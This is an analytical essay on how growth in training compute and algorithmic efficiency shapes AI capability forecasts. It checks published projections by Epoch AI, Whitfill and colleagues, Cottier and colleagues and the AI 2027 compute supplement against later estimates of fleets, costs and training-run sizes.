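The consequences show up only when compute growth changes. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024. Suppose that training compute grew 5-fold a year over that time and that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. With efficiency gains of 3 times a year, effective compute grew 15-fold annually, and a tenfold increase was worth 11.9 points. With gains of 6 times, it grew 30-fold, and a tenfold increase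 was worth only 9.5. Both versions fit the past exactly, and both predict another 14 points next year if nothing changes. They come apart if compute growth slows:

| Assumed efficiency gain | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2.5× a year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 14 points | 10.4 points | 5.7 points |
| 6 times a year | 14 points | 11.1 points | 7.4 points |
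| 16 times a year | 14 points | 11.8 points | 8.9 points |
| Proportional to compute growth | 14 points | 8.0 points | 0 points |

The choice between 3 and 6 matters little in a moderate slowdown. It matters much more whether efficiency gains depend on compute growth and slow down with it, as the last row assumes.

There are two reasons to take that row seriously. First, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers may owe much of their measured progress to larger training runs, in which designs such as the transformer show a bigger advantage, rather than to a steady flow of discoveries. Ho, Denain and colleagues considered whether efficiency improves faster at large scale but had too little data to test this. Second, researchers need compute for the experiments in which they find better algorithms.

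Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast on this second idea. Their measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. The argument has three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A the quality of the algorithms.
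2. A improves through experiments, at a rate that depends on experimental compute E and on how much harder new ideas become to find. In the long run, A then grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of E.
3. If training and experimental compute keep the same shares of the research budget, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research compute.

In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of 5 times a year is about 2.2 times a year. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 7 months. If compute growth fell from 5 times a year to 2.5, the model would predict a doubling every 12 months.

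Whitfill and colleagues tested one implication on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share a training method but differ in compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points. The line flattened at the largest sizes. The larger models were trained on too little text for their size, and correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence limited. It covers only how training compute affects capability, so it can't show that algorithms would improve more slowly with less experimental compute, the assumption that separates this forecast from the others.

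They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. Under these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The method assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute. If they can, the delays would be much shorter.

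The compute history in this forecast is an outside estimate. Whitfill and colleagues converted OpenAI's spending into FLOP by guessing the GPUs, prices and utilisation. The forecast uses only growth rates, so a constant error in that conversion cancels, but an error in how fast computing became cheaper does not. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the past rate of improvement continues, so overstating it adds the same amount to past and future growth. This makes the projected slowdown look too mild and the predicted delay too short.

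Growth in compute could realistically slow. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, capacity would grow 2.5 times a year, compared with 3 times from 2023 to 2025. Computing power would grow somewhat faster than capacity, since newer chips do more work per watt.

### The models missing from the trend

A growth rate for training compute can be calculated only from models that have compute estimates. In its 2025 forecast of model counts, Epoch AI counted 70 notable new models for 2023, 44 of which had a training compute figure. The number with a figure has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI thinks this is mostly due to incomplete records, partly because the leading developers publish less than they used to.

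The direction of the error depends on how estimators handle missing compute figures. If they leave out the largest closed models, the trend is increasingly based on open models and the few closed ones with some disclosure, so growth at the frontier looks slower than it is. If they impute the missing figures from benchmark scores, they tend to overestimate the compute of efficient models, so growth looks faster than it is.

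A long average can also hide a recent change. Suppose training compute grew 5-fold a year for five and a half years and then stopped growing for a year. The average over the whole period would still be 3.9-fold a year, barely outside Epoch AI's interval. The published estimate of 5-fold annual growth since 2020 is therefore weak evidence about growth in 2026. On that trend, the largest training run by July 2026 would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but the largest known run was still Grok 4's. Either no developer had trained a model that large, or outsiders had been unable to document it.

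A pause in the growth of training runs would help solve the identification problem, but only if researchers knew the size of the runs. If the largest runs did stay at about the size of Grok 4 while capability kept rising, researchers could credit the rise to better methods and to the extra compute that reasoning models use when answering.

Prediction contests also depend on these records. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, and resolves the question using Epoch AI's database or estimates by other research organisations. Forecasters therefore have to predict both whether the run will happen and whether outsiders will learn enough to estimate its compute.

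### Three forecasts checked

Cottier and colleagues projected in 2024 that a training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Costs that start at $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 and grow 2.4 times a year reach $1.1 billion after 3.8 years. On the same trend, a model released in July 2025 would cost about $305 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that month, cost $490 million, also for amortised hardware and electricity. That estimate implies growth of about 2.9 times a year since GPT-4, close to the rate of about 3 that Cottier and colleagues found when they excluded models trained on Google's TPUs.

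From Grok 4's level, the cost has to grow only 1.6 times a year to reach $1 billion on schedule. The forecast is probably right, and may have been too cautious, but no public estimate yet confirms a billion-dollar run. Cottier and colleagues also cite Amodei's claim that a single run would cost close to $1 billion in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost slightly less than half that.

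Forecasts of how many models will pass a compute threshold are harder to check. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its forecast for the start of 2027 was about 10 in a conservative scenario and about 80 in an aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above the European threshold of 10²⁵. Interpolating Epoch AI's forecast to the same date gives roughly 140 models above 10²⁶, near the top of the paper's range.

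An error that inflates every compute estimate by the same factor still changes these forecasts. Epoch AI predicts that the number of models above the compute threshold will triple to 30 between the start of 2026 and the start of 2027. If all compute estimates are three times too high, models reach the threshold about eight months later than predicted, and the true count for early 2027 is about 14.

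Nobody seems to have published a count of models above 10²⁶ FLOP for 2026. The obvious candidates from 2025 are Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Every hardware estimate puts GPT-4.5 above the threshold, but the estimate from benchmark scores puts it below. Epoch AI counts only new base models, so Grok 4 would not count separately if xAI built it by training Grok 3 further. That leaves between one and three models, against a forecast of 10. Fewer companies may have trained such models than forecast, or several may have done so without releasing enough information for outsiders to estimate the compute.

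*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI companies reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its supplement on compute, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made projections specific enough to compare with later estimates:

| Quantity | Dean's figure | Later outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2024 | 460,000 H100-equivalents | 384,000 |
| Anthropic's fleet, end of 2024 | 360,000 H100-equivalents | 209,000 |
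| Leading company's fleet, 2025 average | 1 million H100-equivalents | about 900,000 (OpenAI) |
| AI chips worldwide, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 16 million |
| Largest training run by May 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (GPT-4.5, middle estimate) |
| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |

Dean forecast the leading company's fleet and the world total well, but his projected training runs were much too large. One reason is that he assumed OpenAI had used 40% of its compute for training runs in 2024 and 4% for research experiments. Epoch AI's estimate of $480 million for final runs is only about 7% of the company's 2024 cloud bill. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because Dean's 40% also covers runs that never led to a release, but the gap is very wide.

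His projected training runs grow from 10²⁷ FLOP in May 2025 to 2 × 10²⁸ in March 2027, or 5.1 times a year. They are too high by a nearly constant factor of 2.6 to 2.9 compared with a line that starts at Grok 4 and grows 5-fold a year, and they reach each level seven to eight months early. If training runs had kept growing at the old rate, his error would have been the harmless kind, which shifts the dates but not the growth rate.

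The largest training runs may not have kept growing. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project reviewed its own scenario and judged compute growth to be mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run. Its best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though it described its uncertainty as extremely wide. Across all quantitative predictions, it estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

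Their review also shows how much a compute assumption can change a forecast. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Once they allowed for slower growth in training compute and the number of human researchers, the period shifted to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Yet AI Futures Project says most of its uncertainty about timing comes from what a given amount of compute can achieve, not from the amount of compute.

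### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 as evidence

DeepSeek-V3 had almost no effect on the measured growth of frontier compute because it was not among the largest training runs. Well over ten known models had used more than its 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But some commentators thought it broke the trend in efficiency and concluded that American companies were overspending on chips, while Amodei and Epoch AI thought it continued the trend.

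The two readings lead to different forecasts of compute. If V3 had shown that large clusters were unnecessary, spending on them should have slowed, but it didn't. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. This is strong evidence against the prediction of falling demand, but it doesn't prove that V3's efficiency was on trend. A sudden gain in efficiency could also lead companies to spend more, because each chip would provide more capability.

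GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which looks like a break in the trend to someone who forecasts from the largest training run. AI Futures Project's guess that no later run had clearly exceeded GPT-4.5 is consistent with such a break. Epoch AI expected only a temporary dip, and in November 2026 its trend page still listed growth of 5x a year.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, one smaller training run would matter little, because total research compute drives progress and OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled during 2025. Their forecast would change if that total grew more slowly. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts such a slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that pace, matching the increase over the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. GPT-5's size neither confirms nor refutes that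 prediction, because OpenAI chose a smaller run when it had the chips for a larger one.
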